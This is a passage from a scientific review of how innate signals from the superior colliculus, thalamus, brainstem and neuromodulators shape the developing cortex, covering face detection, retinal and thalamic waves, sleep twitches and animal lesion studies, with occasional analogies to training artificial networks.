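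Speed probably matters less to newborns than to adult monkeys, because newborns take much longer to begin an eye movement. A signal that arrived 40 milliseconds later would serve them almost as well. The timing does show that an adult's colliculus can distinguish faces from other objects before the cortical areas that specialise in faces do.

### Silencing the route through the cortex

Yu and colleagues expected the early face signal to come straight from the retina. If so, it should survive blocking the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and V1. They injected a drug to temporarily silence part of this nucleus while recording from 114 neurons in the colliculus. The monkeys became effectively blind in one region of the visual field, failing to look at 90% of targets there, compared with 13% before the injection. Visual responses to that region almost disappeared in the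 colliculus, and so did the preference for faces.

Primates have no known direct connection from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the colliculus, so the signals probably travel to V1 and then down to the colliculus. Katz and colleagues later tested this by silencing parts of V1. When an image lay entirely within the resulting blind region, responses in the colliculus fell by 95%. They fell by 78% when the image lay partly within the region and by 11% when it hardly overlapped the region.

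The experiments also ruled out several other explanations. The neurons still fired bursts before eye movements, so the drug had not simply made them unable to fire. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct connection from the retina, did not restore the visual responses. Nor did silencing the opposite colliculus, which might have been inhibiting the recorded one. A tracer injected into one monkey's colliculus later reached cells in the retina, so repeated recordings had not destroyed the direct connection. That connection seems almost unable to make collicular neurons fire without input from the cortex.

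These results could arise without V1 recognising faces. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of V1 whose units detected edges at different positions, angles and scales. A weighted sum of the units' outputs separated faces from other images with about 80% accuracy, close to the early performance of the colliculus, but did poorly at separating the other categories from one another. A model of the lateral geniculate nucleus did much worse at detecting faces. The colliculus could therefore favour faces by giving the right weights to edge signals from V1. But Yu and colleagues found the weights by training the model on labelled images. In a monkey, the weights might have been set by evolution or learned from years of seeing faces.

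This is a problem for the purely subcortical account, which was appealing because it let the colliculus detect a face while the visual cortex was still immature. It also complicates Byrnes's argument for a separate innate detector. If the colliculus gets its visual input from V1, and V1 learns from scratch, the genome cannot encode in advance what V1's signals will mean.

One possible explanation is that a newborn macaque's cortical maps are orderly enough that the genome might specify which parts of V1 should excite a given site in the colliculus. But then a small part of the cortex would be doing something useful before it had learned anything, which Byrnes's hypothesis excludes. The other is that newborns, unlike adults, rely on the direct connection from the retina to the colliculus.

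### Why adult monkeys cannot settle the newborn case

The direct connection can apparently become more effective when the brain has time to adapt. Katz and colleagues note that the colliculus still responds to visual events in monkeys with permanent damage to V1, perhaps because other inputs have strengthened over weeks or months. In an older experiment on anaesthetised monkeys, the very top of the colliculus still responded after some layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus were blocked. The retina might similarly have more influence in an immature brain. Katz and colleagues suggest that the direct connection may instead matter mainly for building the colliculus's map during development. In that case, it might never carry much information about faces.

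Visual signals may also reach the cortex's face areas by another path when V1 is damaged. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* reports activity at two of the usual face patches in a monkey that had lost much of V1. The scans compared faces with a blank grey screen, so they show that these areas still respond to images but not whether they still prefer faces.

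The monkeys in Katz's experiments were 13 to 16 years old. Like the human adults in brain-imaging studies, they had seen faces all their lives, so their colliculus might have learned its preference for faces through its connections with the cortex. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, told The Transmitter that doing the same work in newborn monkeys would settle the developmental debate (*Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*).

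Researchers would ideally record from the colliculus of newborn monkeys that had never seen a face, and silence the lateral geniculate nucleus as before. If the colliculus still preferred faces during the silencing, that would support the original subcortical account, whereas losing the preference would suggest an innate detector that depends on V1. If there were no preference even before the silencing, the colliculus would probably have to learn it, or the newborn's detector would be somewhere else. The experiment would be difficult, because newborn monkeys cannot be trained to keep their eyes on a point while images appear beside it.

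### Signals from the colliculus to the cortex

Some evidence suggests that the colliculus affects how the adult cortex processes faces. In the conference abstract *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) report silencing part of the colliculus while recording from a face patch. Neurons in the patch became less selective for faces, mainly between 70 and 140 milliseconds after an image appeared and mainly in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered. Neurons that preferred bodies also became less selective, but to a lesser extent.

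The colliculus therefore does more than point the eyes, at least in adults. But it affects cortical responses to bodies as well as faces, which suggests that it may partly direct attention to whatever is at a location, without necessarily signaling that the object is a face. The experiment also does not identify the signal's route, which could run through the pulvinar or other areas of the cortex. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit*, Krauzlis says the circuit may also drive the development of more advanced face recognition. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but this experiment cannot test it because it silenced the colliculus only temporarily, and in adults.

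The same researchers have since studied facial expressions. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), an abstract from May, reports that about half of collicular neurons preferred faces to other objects, while 10–15% responded differently to different expressions after about 50 milliseconds. Most of the neurons that distinguished expressions responded best to threatening or fearful faces. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), a paper from September, separates these into two groups with little overlap. One group prefers threat almost immediately, and the other comes to prefer fear after a delay.

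If newborns had such neurons, their brains could not only find faces but also mark some as important, which might teach the amygdala or the cortex how to respond to them. But an adult macaque has had many chances to learn what a threatening face leads to. The delay in the response to fear also leaves time for the cortex to contribute.

### Brain responses in the first days of life

Buiatti and colleagues (2019) used EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, to look for a face signal in human babies one to four days old. They showed images that came and went at a fixed rate and looked for brain activity that followed the same rhythm, a method called frequency tagging. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, the babies' brains responded selectively to a face-like pattern and showed no general preference for top-heavy patterns, which is evidence against the main rival explanation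 of newborns' interest in faces.

Buiatti and colleagues estimated that part of the response came from the cortex. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* lists the fusiform face area, which specialises in faces in adults, as one of the sources. This is surprising if the cortex is too immature to process faces. But many different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same voltages at the scalp, so the location is only approximate. EEG also detects activity in the cortex much more easily than activity deep in the brain, so it could miss a strong signal in the colliculus.

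Even if the location is right, the signal may not originate in the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara acknowledge that subcortical areas may have detected the pattern and passed the result to the cortex. The babies had also had one to four days to learn about faces. The EEG experiment therefore leaves all three origins possible, although it makes it harder to argue that a newborn's cortex plays no part in processing faces.

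An earlier experiment gives some reason to suspect learning. In *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, Farroni, Chiarelli and colleagues (2013) showed 15 babies aged one to five days silent videos of a woman moving her eyes or mouth or playing peekaboo. They shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity. Part of the temporal cortex responded more to the woman than to moving machinery. This response was stronger in older babies, but it did not depend on how long they had spent in the womb.

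The result suggests that a few days of seeing people may be enough to change how the cortex responds to them, because if the cortex were maturing on a fixed schedule, time in the womb should have mattered too. But the finding is tentative. It comes from 15 babies and from the only one of 20 measurement channels in which the response to the woman survived statistical correction. In a second experiment, babies showed no detectable response to a moving arm, but that group was even smaller. Farroni and colleagues also caution that the activity they measured may come after a baby looks at a face and play no part in causing the look.

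### Face neurons in chicks that have never seen a face

Kobylkov and Vallortigara's group recorded from single neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face, so learning about faces could not explain the neurons' responses. The neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, a part of the pallium that researchers often compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Some responded strongly to a simple upright face. *Face processing in animal models* reports that they responded less when the pattern was inverted or asymmetrical, when the researchers filtered out some of its detail, or when only part of the face was present.

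These neurons are better candidates for an innate face detector than any recorded in monkeys. They clearly distinguish upright from inverted patterns, and symmetry cannot explain their preference, because an inverted face is just as symmetrical. The chicks had never seen a face, so they cannot have learned the preference from faces. General visual experience might have contributed, but it is hard to see why it would favour a pattern of two dots above a single dot.

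It is less clear that the pallium itself detects faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara found that the activity of the whole population of neurons indicated a face soon after it appeared. They take this as indirect evidence that an earlier, subcortical stage had already processed the face, and suggest the amygdala as a candidate. Recording from the tectum and the pallium of the same chick would show which distinguishes faces first. Silencing the tectum might show whether the pallium can distinguish faces without it, but could also abolish the pallium's responses to everything, not just to faces.

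Face neurons do not seem to be common in the forebrains of birds. *Searching for Face-Category Representation in the Avian Visual Forebrain* describes recordings from 407 neurons in pigeons learning to distinguish images that included two pigeons' faces. Only 15, about 4%, fired selectively to faces, and their responses were weaker than those of face neurons in mammals. The pigeon recordings came from different regions and used more realistic images, so they don't contradict the chick result. But they suggest that an innate detector for simple face-like patterns need not develop into anything like a primate's face patches.

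### Categories in the infant cortex

Brain scans of older infants locate activity much more precisely than EEG does. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024), Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues scanned 65 infants aged about two and a half to ten months as the infants watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Even in the youngest group, aged two to five months, the fusiform face area and two other regions responded more to faces than to the other categories. The occipital face area, which normally comes earlier in visual processing, did not yet show this preference.

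Yet *Face detection mechanisms* reports that scans of one-month-old monkeys found only a broad response that did not single out faces, even though monkeys mature faster than humans. Differences in method may explain some of this. For example, a moving face in a film probably holds an infant's attention better than a photograph. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) describe previous results from human infants under four months as mixed, especially when images appear in rapid succession.

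O'Doherty and colleagues found visual categories in two-month-olds, but they left out faces in case humans have specialised mechanisms for them. Their pictures included cats, crabs, trees, towels and shopping carts. The ventrotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, still grouped the pictures by category after the researchers accounted for similarities in size, colour, elongation and compactness. It also separated animals from inanimate objects, though much less clearly than at nine months.

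A relay from the colliculus is unlikely to explain these categories. In adult monkeys, the colliculus's early response is selective for faces and very little else, and its later preferences for other objects probably come from the cortex. So the categories more likely result from learning in the cortex or from the cortex's own innate organisation.

O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants' object categories are learned or innate. Few two-month-olds have seen many crabs or shopping carts, but they could group such objects using general features learned from other things they have seen. An artificial network trained on ordinary images learns features of this kind, such as textures and kinds of outline, which help it group objects it has rarely seen. The team found that a trained network matched the infants' brain activity better than an untrained one with the same architecture.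 This result fits learning, but evolution could conceivably have produced similar features.

The lateral occipital cortex, which helps adults recognise shapes, lagged behind the other regions and showed no reliable categories at two months. It usually comes before the ventrotemporal cortex in visual processing, so the cortex does not seem to develop its categories one stage at a time. However, O'Doherty said in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that her team had not examined whether infants have categories there that differ between individuals. Scanning newborns would help to separate learning from innate organisation, but only within hours of birth, before they had seen much.

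### A face network before birth?

In *Development of the social perception pathway across the third trimester of gestation* (October 2026), Chawarska, Scheinost and colleagues at Yale described networks in the fetal brain that later process faces and social signals. They analysed 110 brain scans of fetuses and 477 of newborns, none of whom were shown faces. They measured functional connectivity, the extent to which activity in different regions rises and falls together while the brain is at rest.

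They studied two chains of regions. The social pathway runs along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain that responds to moving faces and voices in adults. The face pathway runs from V1 to the fusiform face area. In the table, zero means that activity in the regions is unrelated. Ages are in weeks since the mother's last period, so birth is usually at about 40 weeks.

| Connection | 28 weeks | 34 weeks | 40 weeks | 44 weeks |
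|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social pathway, right side | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Social pathway, left side | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Face pathway, right side | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Face pathway, left side | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Between the two pathways, right side | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Both pathways were detectable by 28 weeks, so their basic connections cannot depend on seeing faces. This is the best evidence in humans that some of the relevant organisation is innate to the cortex. But it only shows which regions communicate, and a region can have the right connections without being able to recognise anything. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch explicitly allows the genome to specify large-scale wiring. The regions may also be active together because the thalamus sends signals to all of them.

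Most of the strengthening happened after 34 weeks, a period that includes birth and the first weeks of seeing people. Chawarska and colleagues used different scanner settings for fetuses and newborns, which could have produced some of the change. A uniform measurement error is unlikely, because they found the same trends in 45 babies scanned both before and after birth, and the right face pathway did not strengthen reliably overall. Neither check can separate the effects of maturation from those of experience.

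These connections may be related to behaviour. *Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* (Chawarska, Vernetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that newborns with stronger connectivity in the right social pathway paid more attention to faces at four months. Early brain maturation could explain both measures, but only if it shows up more in the social pathway than in the face pathway, because connectivity in the face pathway did not predict attention to faces.

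## Experiments on how the thalamus and brainstem control cortical change

The visual cortex has much of its large-scale organisation before birth, so something other than sight must produce it. Molecules that guide growing nerve fibres produce part of this organisation, and electrical activity that the nervous system generates by itself produces some of the rest. Later, signals from the thalamus, brainstem and basal forebrain affect whether cortical connections change at all. Researchers can switch many of these signals off in rats and mice, so the evidence is more direct than it is for face preferences in babies.

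An informative signal depends on something the cortex has to learn about, such as which points on the retina are neighbours or which sound comes before food. A permissive signal allows connections to change but would be the same whatever the animal was sensing. Someone building an artificial network could replace a permissive signal with a learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the network's connections change at each stage of training, but would need to replace an informative signal with something that carries the same information.

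### Waves in the retina before sight

Before mice can see, spontaneous waves sweep across their retinas in three stages, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. Diffuse waves begin about 16 days after conception. After birth, slow, more coherent waves that depend on the chemical acetylcholine cross large parts of the retina about once a minute. Faster waves replace them at about ten days of age. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* reports that retinal waves trigger bursts in the visual cortex of newborn rats, and that a mouse's visual cortex responds to the waves in the first week, before it responds to visual stimulation.

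Neighbouring cells fire together in a wave and distant cells do not, so a rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together can sharpen a map of the retina. The wave carries information about the layout of the eye, but not about any object.

The last waves may be more like a preview of what the animal will see. Ge and colleagues (2021) found that for a few days before mice open their eyes, the waves tend to travel in the direction that a scene moves across the retina when an animal walks forwards (optic flow). When they disrupted the direction of the waves, neurons in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to the direction of movement. This is good evidence that the pattern of the waves matters, although the effect was in the colliculus, not the cortex.

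Other results are harder to interpret. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction* describes mice with a mutation that removes the normal waves of the first week. Neurons in their retinas almost completely lost their selectivity for horizontal movement, whereas a lack of visual experience had little effect. But the later waves in the mutants still had their usual bias in direction, so a missing preview of optic flow cannot explain the loss. The early waves might only have allowed the cells to mature. (Other recordings suggest that the later waves do lose their bias without the same receptor, so even this is unsettled.)

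*Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted fibres from the retina into the auditory pathway, so that the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. The auditory cortex then developed clusters of neurons tuned to lines at particular angles, much like those in V1. This supports Byrnes's view that different areas of the cortex run similar learning algorithms. It is weaker evidence about waves, because the rerouted fibres also carried ordinary visual signals once the animals could see.

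Seeing real images too early can harm the development of the visual cortex. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, researchers showed patterned images to young ferrets before their eyes would naturally have opened, and neurons in V1 developed abnormal responses. The images may have disrupted the retinal waves, or the cortex may have learned from them before it was ready. Either way, someone building a system that closely copies the cortex might have to control when each kind of data arrives as well as what it contains.

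### Preparation for sight in the human womb

Researchers cannot stop the waves in a human fetus, but they can look for the maps that the waves might produce. idw's *Neue Studie aus Kiel* (2026), a university press release, describes a study led by Michael Skeide that used brain scans of 871 people, from fetuses at 21 weeks of pregnancy to adults. The team measured how closely resting activity in V1 matched activity in the neighbouring visual areas V2 and V3. They compared these links with adult maps to reconstruct which part of the visual field each point in V2 and V3 represents, in terms of its distance and direction from the centre. The basic adult layout was already present at 21 weeks. Fetuses do not open their eyes until about 28 weeks, so they cannot have learned it by looking.

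The result averages hundreds of scans because the signal from one fetus is too weak to use. The method also relies on adult maps, so it detects the adult layout better than a different layout that might precede it.

Skeide's team suspects that retinal waves organise the maps, but Bock, Binda and colleagues (2015), in *Resting-State Retinotopic Organization in the Absence of Retinal Input and Visual Experience*, found similar organisation in people whose eyes had never developed and who therefore never had retinal waves. Molecular guidance, or activity that starts in the thalamus, may be enough to form the rough map, with the waves refining it. *Functional organization of the human visual system at birth and across late* (2025) reports that the visual cortex of 584 newborns was already organised into three pathways, but this finding doesn't show what caused that organisation either.

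A finding about smoking hints indirectly that the waves matter in humans. *Un cerveau en formation bien avant la naissance* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Tomas Paus found a smaller V1 surface in people whose mothers had smoked during pregnancy. Nicotine acts on the kind of receptor that early retinal waves depend on in mice, so it may have disturbed the waves. This is weak evidence, because smoking affects a fetus in many other ways.

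### Thalamic waves and the whisker map

The thalamus generates its own waves before birth, and experiments on mouse whiskers show what happens without them. In the part of a mouse's cortex that processes touch, each large whisker has its own cluster of neurons, called a barrel. The barrels are arranged in the same pattern of rows as the whiskers on the snout.

Antón Bolaños (2019), in *Role of thalamocortical input in the development of sensory cortical maps*, reports that she and her colleagues found an early version of this map in mouse embryos. In brain slices taken shortly before birth, stimulating neighbouring points in the thalamus activated separate columns of cortex. Touching neighbouring points on the snout of a living embryo also activated separate patches of cortex.

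They then bred mice in which about 78% of the neurons in the relevant thalamic nucleus had an extra potassium channel, which makes a neuron harder to excite. The thalamus stayed active, but more frequent and mostly uncoordinated activity replaced its large synchronised waves. In these embryos, stimulating neighbouring points in the thalamus activated heavily overlapping areas of cortex. Barrels are normally visible four days after birth, but the altered mice had none, and they still had none as adults, after weeks of ordinary whisker use. The matching maps in the brainstem and thalamus were normal, and the thalamic neurons still responded to the whiskers.

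The thalamus remained active, so a lack of activity cannot explain the result. The pattern of activity seems to have mattered, as it would if the waves carried information. But the cortex of these mice was also too excitable. In slices from newborns, a drug that blocks one type of glutamate receptor narrowed the cortex's responses to a normal column, so part of the blurring came from overactivity, which the waves normally restrain. The wiring was also less precise, since dye placed at the site of a single barrel spread back to a wider area of the thalamus than in normal mice. Overactivity is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

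The extra channel also continued to affect thalamic neurons in the first week after birth, when barrels form, so the overlapping responses in embryos are better evidence about prenatal waves than the missing barrels are. The experiments measured anatomy and neural activity but not learning, and a mouse with a blurred map and no barrels might still learn a good deal with its whiskers.

Altering thalamic waves has other effects. *Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing* reports that silencing them in the auditory part of the thalamus enlarged the whisker area of the cortex. In *Prenatal tuning of thalamic spontaneous activity patterns regulates somatosensory map resolution*, removing a mouse's large whiskers before birth sharpened the map of its small lip whiskers. Huerga-Gómez, Torres-Romero and colleagues (2026) found in *Thalamic Activity Regulates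 Interneuron Density in the Developing Visual Thalamus* that disrupting thalamic activity permanently raised the proportion of inhibitory neurons in the visual thalamus. So the waves help set the size of cortical areas and the balance of excitation, as well as the order within a map.

The designer of an artificial network could probably supply most of this by other means, since they already know which pixels are neighbours and can wire the network accordingly. Pretraining networks on simulated waves could test whether waves provide anything beyond a good map.

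### Twitches as training data

The brainstem of a rat pup produces enormous numbers of twitches during sleep. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* traces the motor signals for these twitches from the red nucleus, in the midbrain, to the spinal cord and the limbs. Sensory signals from the movement then return through the external cuneate nucleus, lower in the brainstem.

In *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement*, Dooley and Blumberg (2018) recorded from the forelimb area of the motor cortex in rats aged 8 to 12 days. Up to day 10, the neurons responded strongly to twitches but not to movements the rats made while awake. By day 12 they responded to these as well, because the external cuneate nucleus, which is in the brainstem, had stopped blocking the feedback. The brainstem therefore both produces the movements and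 controls which of them the cortex can learn from. Twitches may be good early training data because they are brief and happen against a quiet background, which makes it easier to match each sensation to the muscle that caused it.

These recordings do not show that the cortex learns from twitches, because showing that requires changing the feedback. *Large Scale Cortical Functional Networks Associated with Slow-Wave and Spindle-Burst-Related Spontaneous Activity* describes an experiment by Pearson and colleagues that did this in two-week-old rats. When a pup's tail twitched to one side, a puff of air touched the side that would not normally have felt touch. The pups later made more mistakes when pulling their tails away from a stimulus. They had felt touch along with their twitches, but on the wrong side, so where they felt it must have mattered. However, the skill was a withdrawal reflex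 that did not obviously depend on the cortex. A similar experiment on the forelimb, followed by recordings from the motor cortex, would be more relevant.

Human babies also twitch a lot. But *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep in* notes that between three and six months they increasingly twitch during a sleep stage in which rat pups don't, so the function may differ. If twitches do train the cortex, they would be among the easier innate signals to imitate, because a builder could move a robot's joints one at a time and record what its sensors detect.

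### How the thalamus can permit learning

Once an animal is using its senses, the thalamus can affect whether its cortex learns from them. Gambino and colleagues (2014) moved a mouse's whiskers rhythmically for a minute. This strengthened connections onto neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, a change called long-term potentiation. When they blocked activity in the POm, a higher-order thalamic nucleus, the same stimulation no longer strengthened these connections.

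*Higher-order thalamocortical inputs gate synaptic long-term potentiation via disinhibition* (Williams and Holtmaat, 2018) explains much of the mechanism, using experiments on slices of mouse brain. Upper-layer neurons receive information about the whiskers from layer 4, in the middle of the cortex. Inhibitory neurons called SST cells normally inhibit these upper-layer neurons, and VIP cells inhibit the SST cells. The POm excites the VIP cells, which removes the SST cells' inhibition, and it also excites the upper-layer neurons directly. Williams and Holtmaat stimulated these inputs eight times a second for a minute while suppressing different parts of the circuit with a drug.

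| Inputs stimulated | Part suppressed | Did the connections from layer 4 strengthen? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 and POm | None | Yes |
| Layer 4 and POm | POm | No |
| Layer 4 only | None | In 4 of 7 neurons, with no reliable change on average |
| Layer 4 only | POm | No |
| Layer 4 and POm | SST cells | Yes |
| Layer 4 only | SST cells and POm | No |
| Layer 4 and POm | VIP cells | No |

The strengthening thus required both direct excitation from the POm and relief from inhibition. The four neurons that changed without deliberate stimulation of the POm may have received some POm input by accident, since its fibres pass through layer 4. Only the connections from layer 4 became stronger, not the POm's own. The POm therefore helped determine whether the neurons learned, but the content of that learning came from layer 4. *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger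 and longer lasting* (Zhang and Bruno, 2019) found that, in living rats, the POm excited upper-layer neurons more strongly than feedback from other cortical areas did, and that this excitation lasted up to a second.

The signal from the POm may not be purely permissive. Neske and Cardin, in *Higher-order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state information*, found that such input mainly reflects the animal's state, which a schedule might imitate. But Audette, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Plasticity of Higher-Order Thalamocortical Inputs during Sensory Learning*, found that the POm's connections to the cortex grew stronger when mice were trained to associate a touch to several whiskers with another event, but not when they received the same touch without training. The POm's influence therefore depends partly on what the animal has learned, and its connections can change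 in ways they did not in the slices.

It is also unclear whether the signal is innate. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* lists the superior colliculus and other brainstem structures among the POm's inputs, but some of the strongest inputs come from the cortex itself. Silencing the POm may therefore break a loop that the cortex uses to control its own learning, which would fit Byrnes's view of the thalamus as part of the learning machinery. Silencing only the fibres that run from the brainstem to the POm would be more informative. The existing experiments also block just one form of strengthening for a short time, and a cortex that had never had a POm might learn in some other way.

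Similar loops operate in attention. The pulvinar is the main higher-order nucleus for vision, and recordings from monkeys suggest that it coordinates activity among the cortical areas that process an attended object. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, can suppress signals on their way to the cortex. *Visual Attention Deficits in Schizophrenia Can Arise From Inhibitory Dysfunction in Thalamus* presents a computer model of how it might select among these signals. In the model, the cortex controls the selection. When a group of cortical neurons stays active for about 200 milliseconds, the inhibition of the matching thalamic neurons weakens, so their signals get through while others remain suppressed. Studies of attention in adults reveal little about whether development requires these structures, and early pulvinar lesions are a better test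 of that.

### Chemicals that mark moments for learning

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond and learn, often across large parts of the cortex at once. Noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, in the brainstem, and dopamine comes mostly from the midbrain. The cortex's main source of acetylcholine is the nucleus basalis, in the basal forebrain, so a system that copied only the brainstem and thalamus would lack it.

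Kilgard and Merzenich (1998) played a tone to adult rats while briefly stimulating the nucleus basalis with an electric current. According to *Advice for translational neuroscience*, pairing the stimulation with low sounds increased the number of neurons that responded to them. The change was long-lasting and specific to the paired sound, although the rats had no task.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Cortical encoding of pitch* reports an experiment in which the area of auditory cortex devoted to a practised frequency grew to as much as nine times its size in untrained animals. But cats trained on a similar task showed no such enlargement. And when researchers enlarged part of a rat's map by stimulating the cortex directly, the rat became no better at telling frequencies apart, so a larger map doesn't show that the animal has learned anything useful.

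Noradrenaline can also affect maps. In *Local activation of α2 adrenergic receptors is required for vagus nerve stimulation*, rats learned to press a lever, and researchers stimulated the vagus nerve after each correct press. This stimulation indirectly activates the locus coeruleus. The area of motor cortex for the upper forelimb became larger than in rats that received sham stimulation, but the areas for other body parts did not change reliably. The enlargement required α2 receptors, one type of noradrenaline receptor, in the cortex.

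These chemicals look permissive, since the same molecule reaches many neurons that represent different things. Their timing can nevertheless be informative. A simple model multiplies three quantities:

change in a connection = learning rate × neuromodulator level × joint activity of the two neurons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat hears sounds A and B 100 times each in a day. If the neuromodulator accompanies a random 10% of the sounds, each sound produces about 10 changes, and a learning rate one-tenth as high would produce the same total change without it. Now suppose that sound A usually comes before food, and the neuromodulator accompanies 50% of the A sounds but only 5% of the B sounds. Sound A then produces 50 changes and sound B produces 5. A learning-rate schedule with the same average would give each sound 27.5 changes and lose the information that sound A matters.

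Kilgard and Merzenich supplied this information in their experiment when they chose the tone, but normally the rat's brain has to supply it. *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues* (Robert, Kimchi and colleagues, 2021) reports that acetylcholine neurons in the mouse basal forebrain respond to sensory cues and to rewards and punishments, so their activity is related to what is happening and not just to how alert the animal is.

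Many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Their signal can therefore indicate which way to change behaviour as well as when, which makes dopamine even less like a gate. In young songbirds, the dopamine signal tracks how well each note matches the memorised song.

A learning-rate schedule could therefore replace slow changes in plasticity, such as those that come with age or sleep, but not a signal that depends on events. To replace that signal, a builder would need a rule for which events should cause large updates. The rule need not resemble the nucleus basalis or the locus coeruleus, and the builder could even weight the training examples by hand. In an animal, though, the rule has to begin with something unlearned, such as a response to food or pain, because the cortex cannot at first distinguish important events from unimportant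 ones.

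## Injury, sensory loss and atypical development

Most experiments on the thalamus and neuromodulators measure changes in neural connections, not what the animal can eventually do. Animals and people who grow up without some of the innate signals from the brainstem or thalamus, or without the sense those signals serve, provide more direct evidence about ability.

### Pulvinar damage in infant marmosets

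Newborn marmosets, small South American monkeys, have a strong pathway from the retina through the pulvinar to MT, the cortical area for motion. Bourne and Morrone (2017), in *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain*, describe how this pathway shrinks over the first months as the main route through V1 takes over. They think the early pathway makes MT mature quickly, and that MT then helps develop the areas that guide movement.

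In *Transient visual pathway critical for normal development of primate grasping behavior*, Mundinano, Fox and colleagues (2018) destroyed a small part of the pulvinar in infant marmosets. According to the Australian Regenerative Medicine Institute's *Australian study demonstrates newborn visual pathway vital to reaching and grasping behaviour* (2018), they damaged the left side in four animals aged 14 to 22 days, then compared two of them with two undamaged monkeys at 18 to 22 months. When reaching for objects, the damaged monkeys moved too fast and opened their hands too wide. They also had unusually sparse connections between MT and the posterior parietal cortex, which guides reaching, and fewer cells there had the chemical markers of mature neurons.

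More than a year of ordinary practice at reaching did not repair the fault in these monkeys. But they could still reach for things, so the early pathway seems necessary for reaching normally, though not for reaching at all. The behavioural result comes from only two damaged animals.

Damage in adulthood may matter less than damage early in life. *Optic ataxia in patients with thalamic lesions* reports the unexpected finding that people with pulvinar damage did not typically have optic ataxia, a difficulty in reaching accurately for visible objects. This would make sense if the pulvinar helps the reaching system develop but is not essential afterwards. However, temporarily silencing another part of the pulvinar did disturb reaching in adult macaques, so the patients may have had time to recover.

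The marmoset result is not strong evidence that the midbrain teaches the cortex, because this pathway seems to bypass the superior colliculus. The lesion therefore seems to have removed an early source of visual signals, not brainstem signals about what to attend to. Bourne and Morrone also note that a marmoset's first month corresponds to a period before birth in humans, so a human version of the pathway might have much of its effect before the baby can see anything.

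The same pathway can preserve some vision when other parts of the visual system fail. If a marmoset loses V1 in its first two weeks, the pathway through the pulvinar does not shrink, which may be why early damage to V1 spares more vision than the same damage in an adult. Bourne and Morrone describe a child with severe damage to the fibres leading to V1 on one side, caused by a brain tumour that grew before birth and by surgery at three months. Nobody had noticed a visual problem when doctors examined the child's sight at seven because they suspected dyslexia. The child had lost a little vision at the far edge of the visual field. A scan showed an unusually strong connection between the thalamus and what was probably MT on the damaged side.

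### Damage to the superior colliculus

Adult monkeys recover surprisingly well from losing the colliculus, unless they also lose another structure that can perform some of its functions. The table combines results from *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* and *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*. The frontal eye field is a cortical area that helps direct the eyes.

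| What the monkey loses | Immediate effect | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both colliculi, silenced with a drug | No eye movements towards visual targets | The drug wears off |
| Colliculus | Impaired eye movements | Accurate again, but slower and later to start |
| Frontal eye field | Neglects the opposite side | Mostly recovers |
| V1 | Cannot detect spots of light in the affected area | Detects many of them after a month or two |
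| Colliculus and V1 | Blind where the two affected areas overlap | No sign of the recovery that follows V1 damage alone |
| Colliculus and frontal eye field | No eye movements towards visual targets | Little recovery |

The last row shows why removing these structures one at a time could wrongly suggest that a monkey needs none of them to direct its eyes.

Recovery is also less complete than tests with single targets suggest. Merker (2007) notes that macaques with collicular damage make a smaller variety of eye movements and are hard to distract. A young animal with this damage might learn from a narrower range of things, even though it could look at anything an experimenter showed it.

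Evidence from infants is more relevant, and it comes mainly from capuchin monkeys. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (Soares, Maior and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed both colliculi in infant monkeys and later put food beside a rubber snake. The damaged monkeys took the food, while control monkeys stayed away even after 12 hours without eating. The controls had grown up in a laboratory and had probably never seen a snake. The researchers did not test other frightening objects, so the damaged monkeys may have lost a specific response to snakes or become less fearful in general.

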